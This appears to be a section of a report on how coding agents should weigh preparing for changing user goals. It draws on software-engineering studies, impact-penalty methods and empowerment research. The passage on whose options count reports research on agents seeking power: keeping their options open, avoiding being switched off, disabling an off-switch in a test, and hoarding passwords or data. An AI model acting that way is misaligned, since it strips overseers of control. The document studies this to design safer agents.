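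How much an agent should prepare depends on which of these multiples is closer to the truth. If delay multiplies the work by 100, the agent should prepare for anything with more than a 1% chance of happening, but if it multiplies the work by 3, only for things with more than a one in three chance.

The 171 projects don't prove that late changes are quick, though. All the teams used the same disciplined method, with regular inspections, and removed 44% of their errors before they wrote any code. The data end at delivery. When a developer fixed several errors in one session, the researchers divided the time equally among them, so the recorded times could conceal a few hard fixes among many easy ones. The times also varied widely. One in ten requirements errors took more than 42 minutes to fix in the first review, and one in ten took more than 126 minutes in the final system test.

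More importantly for an agent, these were mistakes rather than changes of goal. The shop owner who asks for a second currency on Wednesday is asking for a new feature, and nobody would expect to add one in 24 minutes by the methods of 2014. Menzies and colleagues also allow that the effect may persist in very large or complicated systems. They cite Elssamadisy and Schalliol, who reported that rework took more effort as the program grew on an extreme programming project with 50 people and half a million lines of code. The evidence is enough to reject a hundredfold rise as a general law, especially for small jobs, but it doesn't show that a late change of goal takes about as much effort as an early one.

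Even a steep rise in the cost of late changes wouldn't necessarily favour a flexible build. People have mostly used Boehm's curve, which plots that rise, to argue for finding out sooner what the user wants, by studying the requirements thoroughly and showing users a prototype. The curve supports extra structure only where that structure would make a late change cheaper.

### Paying to keep doors open

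People may also overvalue options just because they are about to lose them. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had people play a computer game with three doors and a fixed number of clicks. Players could use a click to earn money in the room they were in or to move to another room. In one version, doors that a player neglected gradually shrank and then vanished. Players in that version kept going back to save the doors and earned less as a result. They did this even when the rooms offered little, and practice and information about the payoffs didn't stop them. The last experiment suggested that the players disliked losing an option more than they valued flexibility.

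Because Shin and Ariely designed the game so that the doors weren't worth saving, it can't show how often flexibility in software is wasted. But it does give a reason not to treat a user's wish to keep an option open as evidence that they'll need it. If an agent asks the owner whether to leave room for a second currency, the owner may well say yes without any plans to trade abroad. A better question would be how likely they are to need one this month.

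### Code that is cheap enough to discard

A newer argument for the narrow build is that agents write code so easily that people can replace a program instead of changing it. Chad Fowler, another programmer, argues in *Regenerative Software* (2025) that most software practices assume code takes a lot of work to write and is dangerous to replace. With agents, a team can keep the specification, a written account of what the program must do, and generate a new program whenever the specification changes. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that people should review the specification instead of the code. In the shop, the agent would add Wednesday's requests to the specification, delete Monday's program and write a new one, so it would have no reason to make Monday's program easy to change.

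Beck defends the narrow build on different grounds in a restatement of YAGNI for coding agents, which he published but a language model wrote. It says the rule was never about saving typing and gives two other reasons to wait. Building early gives up the option of building the right thing once more is known, and it spends money sooner than necessary. The second reason hardly matters over four days, since three days' interest at 10% a year is less than a tenth of 1%. The first is the option value argument applied against flexible builds, and it is sound as long as the structure is still easy to add later. The restatement answers that it is only a prediction that adding the structure later will be hard, but it is also only a prediction that adding it will be easy.

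Faster coding doesn't by itself favour either side. As the previous section noted, an agent that does everything ten times as fast doesn't change the threshold of the build rule. The threshold moves only when the extra building time (k), the rework on each design (Rn and Rf) and the hours lost to useless structure (u) fall by different factors. The table shows how it can move, starting from the earlier example, in which half of all changes are foreseen.

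| Situation | k | Rn | Rf | u | Build flexibly if the chance of a change is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, in hours | 3 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| All work ten times faster | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Also, the agent can regenerate the whole program in 0.6 hours | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | never |
| Ten times faster, except that 2 hours of the narrow build's rework are the accountant's | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
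| Ten times faster, except that 1 hour of the extra building time is a person's review | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | never |

Regeneration strengthens the case for the narrow build because it limits rework. The agent can replace Monday's program in 0.6 hours, however badly it was designed. With that limit, the flexible design saves 0.2 hours on a foreseen change and nothing on any other, an average of 0.1 hours per change. Since it takes 0.3 hours to prepare, it would be worth preparing only if the agent expected more than three changes.

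The last two rows both include human work that doesn't get any faster, but they lead to opposite conclusions. In one, flexibility saves the accountant two hours of repairing a spreadsheet. Faster coding makes the flexible build much more attractive here, because the preparation now takes almost no time and the repair would still take two hours. In the other, the flexible design isn't worth building, because it saves only the agent's time and gives somebody an extra hour of code to read.

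### Does regeneration work?

Writing only the code a program needs often works for small, well-tested pieces. Programs usually borrow libraries that can do far more than any one program needs. In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) had an agent replace such libraries with new code that did only what the program used. In 166 of 180 attempts, the program still passed every test it had passed before, and the replacements offered 93% fewer functions for other code to call. The agent did worst with lodash, a large collection of general tools, where 4 of 20 attempts broke something. Singla and Davis chose only programs that already had working tests, and the agent could see those tests while it worked, so untested behaviour could have disappeared unnoticed.

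In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) had a model write a small access-control program ten separate times from the same specification, and all ten versions passed the same tests. An experiment in *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), on programs that look up internet addresses, is closer to the owner's Wednesday message because the specification changed. The researchers added one paragraph asking for a particular defence against forged replies, and had 14 models write their programs again. The weakness was in all 42 of the original programs and in 13 of the 38 new ones. The rate of a different weakness, which the specification already covered, stayed at 24%.

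The models mostly added the new requirement without disturbing the rest, though a third of the programs still failed. When asked directly, 13 of the 14 models could describe the defence, but none had included it until the specification required it. Code written from a specification can therefore lack things the model knows about.

Regenerating a program can lose things that nobody wrote down. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, imagines a payment service with a safeguard that somebody added after a failure but never documented or tested. An agent working from the specification leaves it out, and the new version passes every test. Writing everything down can take more text than the code itself. Treude describes an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein in which Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times, and all three versions passed all 37 checks. The notes and tests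 that made this possible ran to 805 lines.

In *Djinnlang* (2026), Henniger, Chong and Amin apply this idea fully. People write only specifications in their programming language, and a model has to prove both that its code meets the specification and that any other code meeting it would give the same outputs. Nobody then needs to read the code, and anyone can discard it. But somebody has to decide in advance what the program should do with every possible input, which is hard for an owner who doesn't yet know whether they want one total or three.

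Most people who write specifications for agents don't work this way. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 software projects. Practitioners wrote specifications selectively, mainly for new features. They found agents more reliable with specifications but spent more time on planning and review. Many also included details of the code, which may help the agent but make the specification go out of date sooner.

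None of these experiments compared an agent modifying an existing program with another starting afresh from the same specification over a series of changing requests. Treude concludes that agents have shown they can replace existing programs, but not that doing so repeatedly is safe or cheaper than maintaining them.

### The costs that remain

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of where the effort goes when agents write all the code. Over 12 weeks, one co-author used Claude to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to disabled people, and read almost none of the code. The project cost about $60,000, of which $50,000 was the engineer's salary and about $2,000 was subscriptions to Claude. The product had 420,000 lines of code. Another 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many, were tests, automatic checks, documentation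 and tools to keep the agents from making mistakes.

The supporting code fits YAGNI well, because the engineer added much of it after an agent had gone wrong in some recurring way, and Davis and colleagues argue that nobody could have specified many of these checks beforehand. The ease of late reorganisation fits YAGNI too. The engineer had agents convert about 100,000 lines of the web interface to another programming language in two days, with no defects that the project's checks could detect. On two later projects, however, the engineer applied the lessons from the start and made faster initial progress, so preparation based on experience seems to have helped, though preparation based on guesses might not have.

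This is a single case with no comparison project, so it can't show that a more flexible or a simpler design would have done worse. The engineer also had 16 years of experience and helped to analyse the results. The case's clearest lesson for the build rule is that human judgement can take up most of the effort when code is quick to produce, so an agent should count the hours its design takes from people separately from its own.

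Some of those people are outside the project. In *The Phoenix Architecture*, Chad Fowler warns that a team can't safely regenerate part of a program if other parts also write to its data or rely on informal knowledge of how it works. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes how, when a team ignores this, the regenerated code no longer matches earlier data formats or interfaces and breaks whatever was connected to them. Fowler therefore wants teams to think more at the start about the boundaries between parts than about anything inside them, which is close to what Baldwin and Clark concluded about design rules.

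In the clothing shop, the agent could write the charts and arithmetic for one shop and one currency, then throw them away on Wednesday with little lost work. It could not recreate the accountant's spreadsheet, or work out which currency an old sale was in if nobody had recorded it. Even a strong believer in disposable code therefore has reason to take some extra time on Monday over the spreadsheet and the currency records.

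## The case for leaving unsettled choices to the user

The owner could have settled both matters in a few minutes. They know whether they mean to trade abroad, and they could have called the accountant. Some people think the agent should do the work that every likely goal needs, and hand the unsettled choices back to the owner when somebody has to make them. This avoids both guessing at the owner's next goal by building flexibly and ignoring it by building narrowly.

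Much of Monday's work would have been the same whatever the owner later wanted. For any weekly report, the agent has to read the till's files, deal with refunds and duplicated lines, and check its totals against the till's. It could spend a day on that and decide the report's layout later. But it has to make some choices early. It can't store sales without choosing a format, and every later part of the tool depends on that format.

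### Asking before a commitment

The agent usually does better to ask just before it commits to something, such as deleting a file, publishing an interface or writing to the staff. By then the question is concrete, such as whether the owner has kept copies of these sales files. If the agent asked everything on Monday morning, the owner would face thirty questions before seeing anything, and most of them would turn out not to matter.

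Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of an assistant that books a flight for its owner, Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually chosen cheaper ones. The four available flights range from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9. Any of them might suit her, so the assistant should clarify the trade-off before it decides. It doesn't need to ask when the evidence agrees, as when all of a household robot's sources point to washing dishes with soap.

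Whether a question is worthwhile depends on more than how unsure the agent is. Let w be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the hours lost if it is, and c the hours that the question takes up. The agent should ask if

c < w × L

An agent should ask when acting on a guess would lose the owner more time, on average, than the question would take. Suppose a question takes three minutes of the owner's time, including the interruption. If the agent has a 50% chance of guessing the right chart colours and changing them takes two minutes, guessing loses one minute on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. If it is 95% sure that the owner has copies of the sales files, but reassembling them would take 20 hours, deleting them without asking loses an hour on average, so the agent should ask. OpenAI (2025) included a similar idea in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description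 of how its models should behave. It wanted a model to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask about those where appropriate.

However, questions interrupt people and can break their concentration, as Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. An owner who gets ten requests for approval a day will probably stop reading them. Waiting for answers can also delay the work. An agent that sends a question at eleven on Tuesday night may not get an answer until nine the next morning, and if it stops work in the meantime, it loses ten hours of a four-day job.

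The agent can avoid most of that loss by asking before it needs the answer, working on something else while it waits, and stating what it will do if it gets no reply. The default should be whichever choice is easier to undo. For example, "I'll keep the files unless you tell me to delete them" is safer than "I'll delete the files on Friday unless you object", because a user who is too busy to reply could lose data under the second.

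### Deciding late

Asking doesn't help when the user has no answer yet, but the agent may be able to put the decision off. In *Lean Software Development* (2003), Mary and Tom Poppendieck advise programmers to decide at the "last responsible moment", the point where failing to decide would rule out an important alternative.

The agent can estimate where that point lies. Suppose its preferred layout for the report has a 40% chance of being wrong, and changing it later would take five hours. Choosing now would then lose two hours on average. If the owner is about to look at a draft, and there is a one in four chance that this will settle the question within the hour, waiting an hour saves half an hour on average. On Monday the agent has plenty of other work to do in the meantime, so it should wait. By Wednesday afternoon it may have nothing else to do. Each hour of waiting would then waste an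 hour to save half an hour, so the agent should choose a layout and carry on.

Deciding late differs from the government's decision to leave the forest standing, because the agent keeps working while one choice stays open. It also requires the agent to recognise when it is time to decide, which can be hard. When the accountant connected a spreadsheet to the weekly total, the total's format became much harder to change, although the agent had done nothing that day. An agent that intends to decide late should therefore write down on Monday which choices are still open and which events would close them.

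### Showing several drafts

Seeing two drafts side by side might have helped the owner realize that they wanted a comparison between shops, while a question or a delay would not have.

Toyota designed cars in a related way, which Allen Ward, Jeffrey Liker, John Cristiano and Durward Sobek described in *The Second Toyota Paradox* (1995). Its engineers developed several possible designs for each part in parallel, told other teams what range they were considering, and gradually narrowed the range as tests ruled designs out. A typical carmaker chose one design early and modified it until it worked. Toyota made more prototypes and fixed its specifications later than its competitors, yet developed cars at least as fast. Ward and colleagues argued that this was because other teams could rely on a range that only narrowed, whereas a change to a single chosen design often forced them to start again.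 This is a case study of one unusual company, so it can't show how much of Toyota's speed came from the method. Toyota's engineers were also mostly finding out what would work, while the shop's agent has to find out what somebody wants.

Agents can make drafts much faster than Toyota could make prototypes. Once the sales data is in order, the agent might spend fifteen minutes each on a report with one total, one that compares shops and one arranged by product. If a guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess means three hours of rework, the average rework is 1.2 hours. A second draft is then worth making if it takes less time than that, including the owner's time to look at it. Once the owner chooses, the agent can delete the other drafts, so nobody has to maintain them.

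An agent can make far more drafts than the owner can review. Three open choices with two alternatives each give eight combinations, and hardly anyone wants to compare eight sales reports. The agent has to pick the choice that matters most and vary only that. It also has to keep the drafts private, because sending the staff three versions of the same email would create a new problem.

### Calculating what an action rules out

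An agent can only ask the user in time if it notices that it is about to rule out an option. This is obvious when it deletes a file but easy to miss when it publishes a single total. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, have tried to calculate how much an action rules out. They were concerned that designers often specify the reward wrongly and correct it later, when the agent may already have made the corrected goal unreachable. That problem is slightly different, but for the agent, a corrected reward is much like a change in the user's goals.

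Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. The agent pursues its main goal but loses reward for changing its ability to achieve a list of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The upper sum is the total change in those abilities. Dividing by the lower sum keeps the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

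Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Deleting the sales files would reduce one score to zero and leave the other two unchanged, for a total change of 10 out of 30. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 by default, which makes the penalty for deletion 0.67 × 10/30, or about 0.22. If the freed disk space is worth only 0.05, the agent keeps the files.

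Turner and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms made of squares. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. The weakest point of the flexible build is that it only helps with a foreseen change. If the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others, an agent might keep the user's next goal achievable without guessing what it is. But nobody knows how far this carries over from a few squares to an office, where most randomly chosen goals would be nonsense. The agents also practised for 6,000 rounds in each room, which a shop owner can't offer a coding agent.

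Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the penalty into a bonus. Their agent earns extra reward for leaving things in a state from which it could carry out other tasks:

extra reward = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the chance that task i comes next, and β is the importance of future tasks compared with the present one. D(s) is 1 when the present task is finished and a small number before that. Vᵢ(s) measures how quickly the agent could complete task i from situation s. If each step multiplies the value by 0.9, a task that needs two more steps has a value of 0.81, one that needs ten has a value of 0.35, and an impossible one has a value of 0. The formula therefore accounts for extra work on future tasks as well as for tasks that become impossible. For example, publishing a single total makes a later comparison of shops slower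 but still possible, so the agent's reward would be slightly lower.

A simpler method rewards the agent only for being able to return to where it started. Krakovna and colleagues show that this is the same formula with a single future task. The method fails whenever the job requires an irreversible step. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and once it breaks the first one it can't return to where it started, so it loses no further reward if it sets fire to the kitchen.

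Krakovna and colleagues' own formula had a different fault, which was that it could reward the agent for interfering with people. When someone eats a meal, every future task involving that food becomes impossible, so the agent can increase its reward by taking the food away. An agent that protected the shop owner's options in this way might cancel an update to the till because the new version exports less data. Krakovna and colleagues therefore credit the agent only for tasks that would still have been possible if it had done nothing. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when every action has a predictable result.

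The two teams disagree about when "doing nothing" should start. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. If the comparison ran from the beginning of the job, they argue, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might collect its reward and then throw the vase away, since the vase would have been lost if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues start the comparison at the beginning. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will blow over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so a comparison from that moment gives the agent no reason to shut the door. Similarly, an agent that opens the owner's database to outside connections for a test can be left with no reason to close it afterward, even though closing it is part of the job.

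### Starting a plan and stopping in time

A penalty inside the reward can make an agent too timid. If a plan ends with a step that rules something out, the agent may never begin it, although most of the plan would have been useful and the user might have approved the last step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted an agent that starts on large plans but pauses before it destroys option value, and gets more information at that point. They changed the calculation in two ways:

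impact(s, a) = average over possible goals of max(Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, a), 0)

chosen action = the one with the highest Q(s, a) − λ × impact(s, a)

Here the impact counts only losses, so the agent isn't penalized for becoming better at a goal. The agent subtracts the impact when it chooses its next action, but not when it estimates the value of the whole plan. It therefore starts a plan without accounting for later penalties, and stops when the next action would rule out a goal the user might turn out to have.

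In the shop, this agent would write the import program, run it and check the results, then ask the owner before carrying out the deletion. The owner would have a working import on Monday and lose nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mainly studied how to combine conflicting evidence about a goal, and they ran their experiments in a toy environment, so their results don't show how much pausing would help on a real project.

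The method also has a drawback that the formula doesn't show. Because the agent doesn't account for the pause when it chooses a plan, it could work for ten hours towards a step that the owner then forbids. Pausing halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting, for example if the agent has moved half the shop's records to a new database. A sensible agent would look ahead for the step where it is likely to stop and ask the owner before reaching it.

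### Leaving decisions to the person

All of these formulas measure what the agent can do, but another line of research measures what the person can do. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next, usually in bits. Suppose the owner presses one of four buttons with equal probability. If each button produces a different report, the choice carries two bits of influence. If two of the buttons produce the same report, it carries only 1.5. *AvE* (2020) introduced assistants that act to increase this measure. Such an assistant removes obstacles so that the person can reach their goal themselves, without trying to infer what that goal is.

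Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to writing code. Programmers complain that an assistant starts well and then continues into decisions that weren't its to make, so that they accept a large block of code and spend their time repairing the part it got wrong. Ellis and colleagues' method, Empower, trains the assistant to write what is predictable and stop where a real choice begins. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random place, and selects the longest continuation that satisfies

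−log P(next i tokens | program so far) < η

P is the probability a language model assigns to the whole continuation, and η is a threshold the researchers choose. With base-2 logarithms, the continuation's probability must be above 2^−η. Suppose 2^−η is 0.8 and the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first two together have a probability of about 0.86, and all three about 0.43, so the assistant learns to write two tokens and then stop. No one has to rate its suggestions, because all the training material comes from finished programs.

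Eighteen people tried Empower and another assistant without knowing which was which. The other assistant was the same small model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Seventy-eight percent said they would prefer to use Empower (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. Participants didn't reliably find its suggestions more relevant.

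People seem to like an assistant that stops its suggestions at the right point, though programmers rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from even the better one. This setting is very different from a four-day job. An average suggestion was 44 characters long, about half a line of code. The programmer saw each one before it took effect, and nothing the assistant wrote could send an email or delete a file. All the problems came from programming competitions, where the goal doesn't change. A language model wrote the programs used for training, so the method learned what is predictable to one model from code written by another.

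A more basic difficulty in applying the rule to longer work is that predictable steps can still be irreversible. Deleting temporary files after an import is so common that a language model might well give it a high probability, and an agent that stopped only at surprising steps would delete them without stopping. Other choices, such as the colours of a chart, are hard to predict but hardly matter. An agent working for days would need the threshold to depend on what a wrong step would destroy, as in the rule for asking questions.

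### Whose options?

The agent's abilities are a convenient substitute for the user's, but the two can come apart. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an assistant that doesn't yet know its goal and will hear it from a person later. A restaurant kitchen before the first order is in this position. If there is a fixed chance p of hearing the goal at each step, the assistant should meanwhile act as though its reward in situation s were

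(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V(s)]

E is the average over all the goals the person might have. R(s) is the immediate reward under one of those goals, and V(s) is the most reward the assistant could get from situation s onwards if it knew that goal. When p is small, the assistant should mostly act on its average guess. When p is larger, it should put more effort into preparing, as cooks chop onions before anyone has ordered. This is a mathematical argument for doing what every likely goal needs, and it holds exactly under the model's assumptions.

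But V(s) measures the assistant's power. In the model that does no harm, because the person always gets to announce the goal and the assistant can't delay the announcement. Outside the model, the assistant might be able to delay it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent which maximises its own power may prevent people from correcting it, or may move too far away for them to reach it easily. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved more generally that in a range of situations, for most goals an agent could have, one of the best strategies is to keep its own options open and avoid being switched off. The theorem concerns ideal decision-makers, although Turner extends it to a wide range of others. It doesn't measure how often today's coding agents behave this way.

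The risk explains why attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at serving the user. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent about to be switched off can increase its future abilities by hiding. The version that learned without a model of its surroundings still failed a test in which it should have left its off-switch alone. Its penalty compared only one step at a time, and the measured gain was still small one step after the agent disabled the switch. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method counts only losses, so it lacks this protection.

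On a software job, an agent trying to be ready for anything might do dangerous things that would probably look ordinary, such as keeping the database password, copying the customer list into its own files, or leaving extra servers running. A simple safeguard is to count an option as open only if the owner could still use it after dismissing the agent. This rule allows copies of the sales files but excludes a password that only the agent holds.

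Measuring the user's options directly avoids part of this problem but can leave other people worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one person's empowerment in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained ones reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds, depending on the conditions. This can happen without any hostile aim, because clearing one person's path in a small shared space full of movable boxes can easily block another's.

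In an example from Yang and colleagues, an assistant keeps a manager's schedule flexible by reserving scarce meeting rooms, leaving none for anyone else. A coding assistant might likewise suggest changes to shared systems that break other developers' work. The results vary too widely to predict how often this happens in offices, and they come from simulations in which people never complain or adapt. But the rate of harm depended strongly on the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage, so helpful assistants don't inevitably cause this harm.

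Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticised earlier methods for protecting only the agent's own future abilities. They add other people's expected welfare to the agent's reward, weighted by how much the agent should care about them. In one example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after the agent has stopped needing it, because putting it back takes effort. With enough weight on the others, the agent returns the tool. Somebody still has to choose the weights. On Tuesday, the shop's agent kept the owner's options open by asking six assistants to export the day's sales every evening, and it never compared the owner's benefit with the assistants' lost time.

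### What the agent should disclose

An agent's caution has consequences for the owner, just as its guesses do. If the agent spends an afternoon on structure nobody requested, or on three drafts when one would do, the owner should at least know about it. A useful note would give the assumption, the time spent and how to reverse the choice. For example, the agent might write, "I've stored a currency with each sale in case you trade abroad. It took twenty minutes." The owner can read this in a few seconds and may reply that they are about to buy a shop across the border, so the agent can learn what it would otherwise have had to ask, without delaying the job.

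The agent can make small, easily removed additions and leave a note afterwards, but it should propose larger ones first. Building a reader for every kind of file would take six hours, and an owner who expected a report on Tuesday could reasonably object to learning on Wednesday that the agent had spent the time on that instead.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make many of these agents, have both published relevant guidance. *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

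OpenAI prefers explicit limits on scope. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Model Spec about a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model should propose precise terms, with a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. For the shop, the equivalent would be to agree on Monday how many hours the agent may spend preparing for changes. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, but treats this as one habit of a conscientious professional. Another is to flag a course of action that seems mistaken and then respect the other person's decision.

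Anthropic and OpenAI both warn their models against reading instructions too literally or too liberally. Anthropic also asks Claude to attend to the goals and unstated standards behind them. According to the OpenAI passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what they "really" want substitutes its own judgement for theirs. It may predict what a user would decide on reflection, and may raise the point with them, but must not act as though they had already decided. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, for instance, that a model may compare job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct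 them.

An agent can leave unsettled choices to the user and still add a currency field with a note attached. It is harder to reconcile this principle with silently designing the whole tool for the chain of shops the agent expects the owner to have one day.

The guidance differs more over steps that are hard to reverse. Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. This is close to the position in this section. It also gives the agent a good deal of discretion, since Claude has to judge which actions are destructive. Claude's constitution limits that discretion by putting not undermining appropriate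 human oversight before being helpful, so an agent can't justify avoiding correction by pointing to the future requests it could then fulfil.

OpenAI requires its models to control and report side effects, and to treat them as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. In October it began letting users override the rule on controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference. It benefits owners, who can tell the agent to stop asking about old files and delete them.

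OpenAI also covers users who go back on an earlier instruction. In an example Mowshowitz describes, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model checks once and orders the cake if the user confirms. If the user explicitly sets the earlier rule aside when asking for the cake, the model doesn't need to check. By the same reasoning, if the owner told the agent on Monday never to delete anything and wrote on Wednesday "clear out the old files", the agent should ask whether they mean the originals too, and then do as they say.

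## How often goals change, and how much can be foreseen

A flexible build saves time only if the user's goals change and the agent prepared for that kind of change. There seem to be no good figures on how often either happens when agents work for days at a time. The closest evidence comes from older software projects, records of people using coding agents for shorter stretches, and a benchmark in which the user's requests arrive in stages.

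### How often users change their minds

Software engineers use the term requirements volatility for how much a project's requirements change after work has started. The best-known figures date from the 1990s, when Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on thousands of projects, estimated that requirements grew by about 2% a month after a team first agreed on them. At that rate, requirements grow by about a quarter over a year, but by less than 0.3% over four days.

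Figures like this don't apply well to agents, because only some changes in goals depend on how much time has passed. An agent's speed at writing software doesn't affect the chance that the owner will buy a shop across the border this week. Other changes depend on how much work has been done, since people change their minds when they see drafts. An agent that did a year's programming in four days might show the owner as many drafts in that time as a human team would in a year, and the owner might change their mind as many times.

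*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model classified the user in each session as one of four types. One type, the mind changer, redirects the goal partway through. For example, one user asked the agent to hide a command and later wanted it removed altogether. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the rest, or roughly 6.6% overall.

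In sessions with Claude Code, users complained far more often than they changed their goals. They interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work about half the time, while the agent asked a question in only about 3% of turns. The most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected how the agent pursued it. An agent that treated every complaint as a sign of changing goals would prepare for far too much change.

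The true rate of goal changes could be well above 6.6%. Each session got only one label, so a user who mostly corrected details and changed the goal once may not count as a mind changer. The collection also misses sessions whose output the user abandoned, which would include many cancellations. The sessions are mostly quick exchanges, with a median turn of about 20 seconds, so the figure misses users who change their minds overnight and open a new session. The users were open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the language model's labels at face value.

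As a rough guide, suppose a four-day job is like ten of these sessions, each with an independent 6.6% chance of a goal change. The chance of at least one change is then about 50%, and the average number of changes is 0.66. If the job is like twenty sessions, the average is 1.3. Nobody knows which is closer, and the difference is large enough to reverse the build rule's answer.

The records are more informative about when users step in. The agent had just finished a plan in 14.7% of the cases where a user interrupted it, although finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. So a plan seems to prompt objections much as a draft does, but before there is any code to rework.

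In *HorizonBench* (2026), Li, Paranjape and colleagues measured how often events in people's lives change what they want. They asked 160 people to name something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and six of their preferences that it might affect, then to rate those preferences before and after. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The participants had picked these preferences themselves, so people may not be very good at guessing which of their wishes will change. But the study covered everyday matters such as food and working habits, and a holiday changes someone's taste in food much less reliably than opening a shop in another country changes what a sales report has to do.

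### A test with requests in stages

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much can be foreseen. Its test, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 existing software projects. Each task starts from at least two requests that real users had posted publicly. The researchers turned these into a sequence of two to eight stages, though 33 of the tasks have only two.

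One task involves Excalidraw, a drawing program. The user first asks for a menu for creating connected shapes and converting one shape into another. Later, the user asks for arrows that reroute when someone drags a shape, for blur effects, and for a way to use one shape to crop others. After each stage, automatic tests check the new feature, the features requested earlier, and the program's original features.

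Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, making 2,196 attempts in all. The final requirements were the same each time.

| How the user gave the requirements | Tasks completed | Average tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| In stages | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| In stages, with up to two rounds of corrections per stage | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

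Every model improved at both steps. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 59.0% to 68.9% and then to 72.1%. The weakest, Hy3, rose from 21.3% to 32.8% and then to 36.1%.

Agents that didn't know the later requirements finished more often than agents that knew them all, but extra effort could explain the whole gain. They got a fresh turn at each stage and used about 75% more tokens, while an agent that received everything at the start had a single session. The result may therefore not favor the narrow build, and a safer conclusion is that learning of requirements late didn't stop agents from meeting them.

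Part of the further gain from corrections comes from ordinary variation between attempts. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without corrections and completed it when corrections were available, but in 57 of those cases it received no correction during the successful attempt. When agents failed a stage and were told so, they got everything working within two tries only 15.4% of the time. In about a fifth of the cases where agents repaired an individual requirement, another was still unmet.

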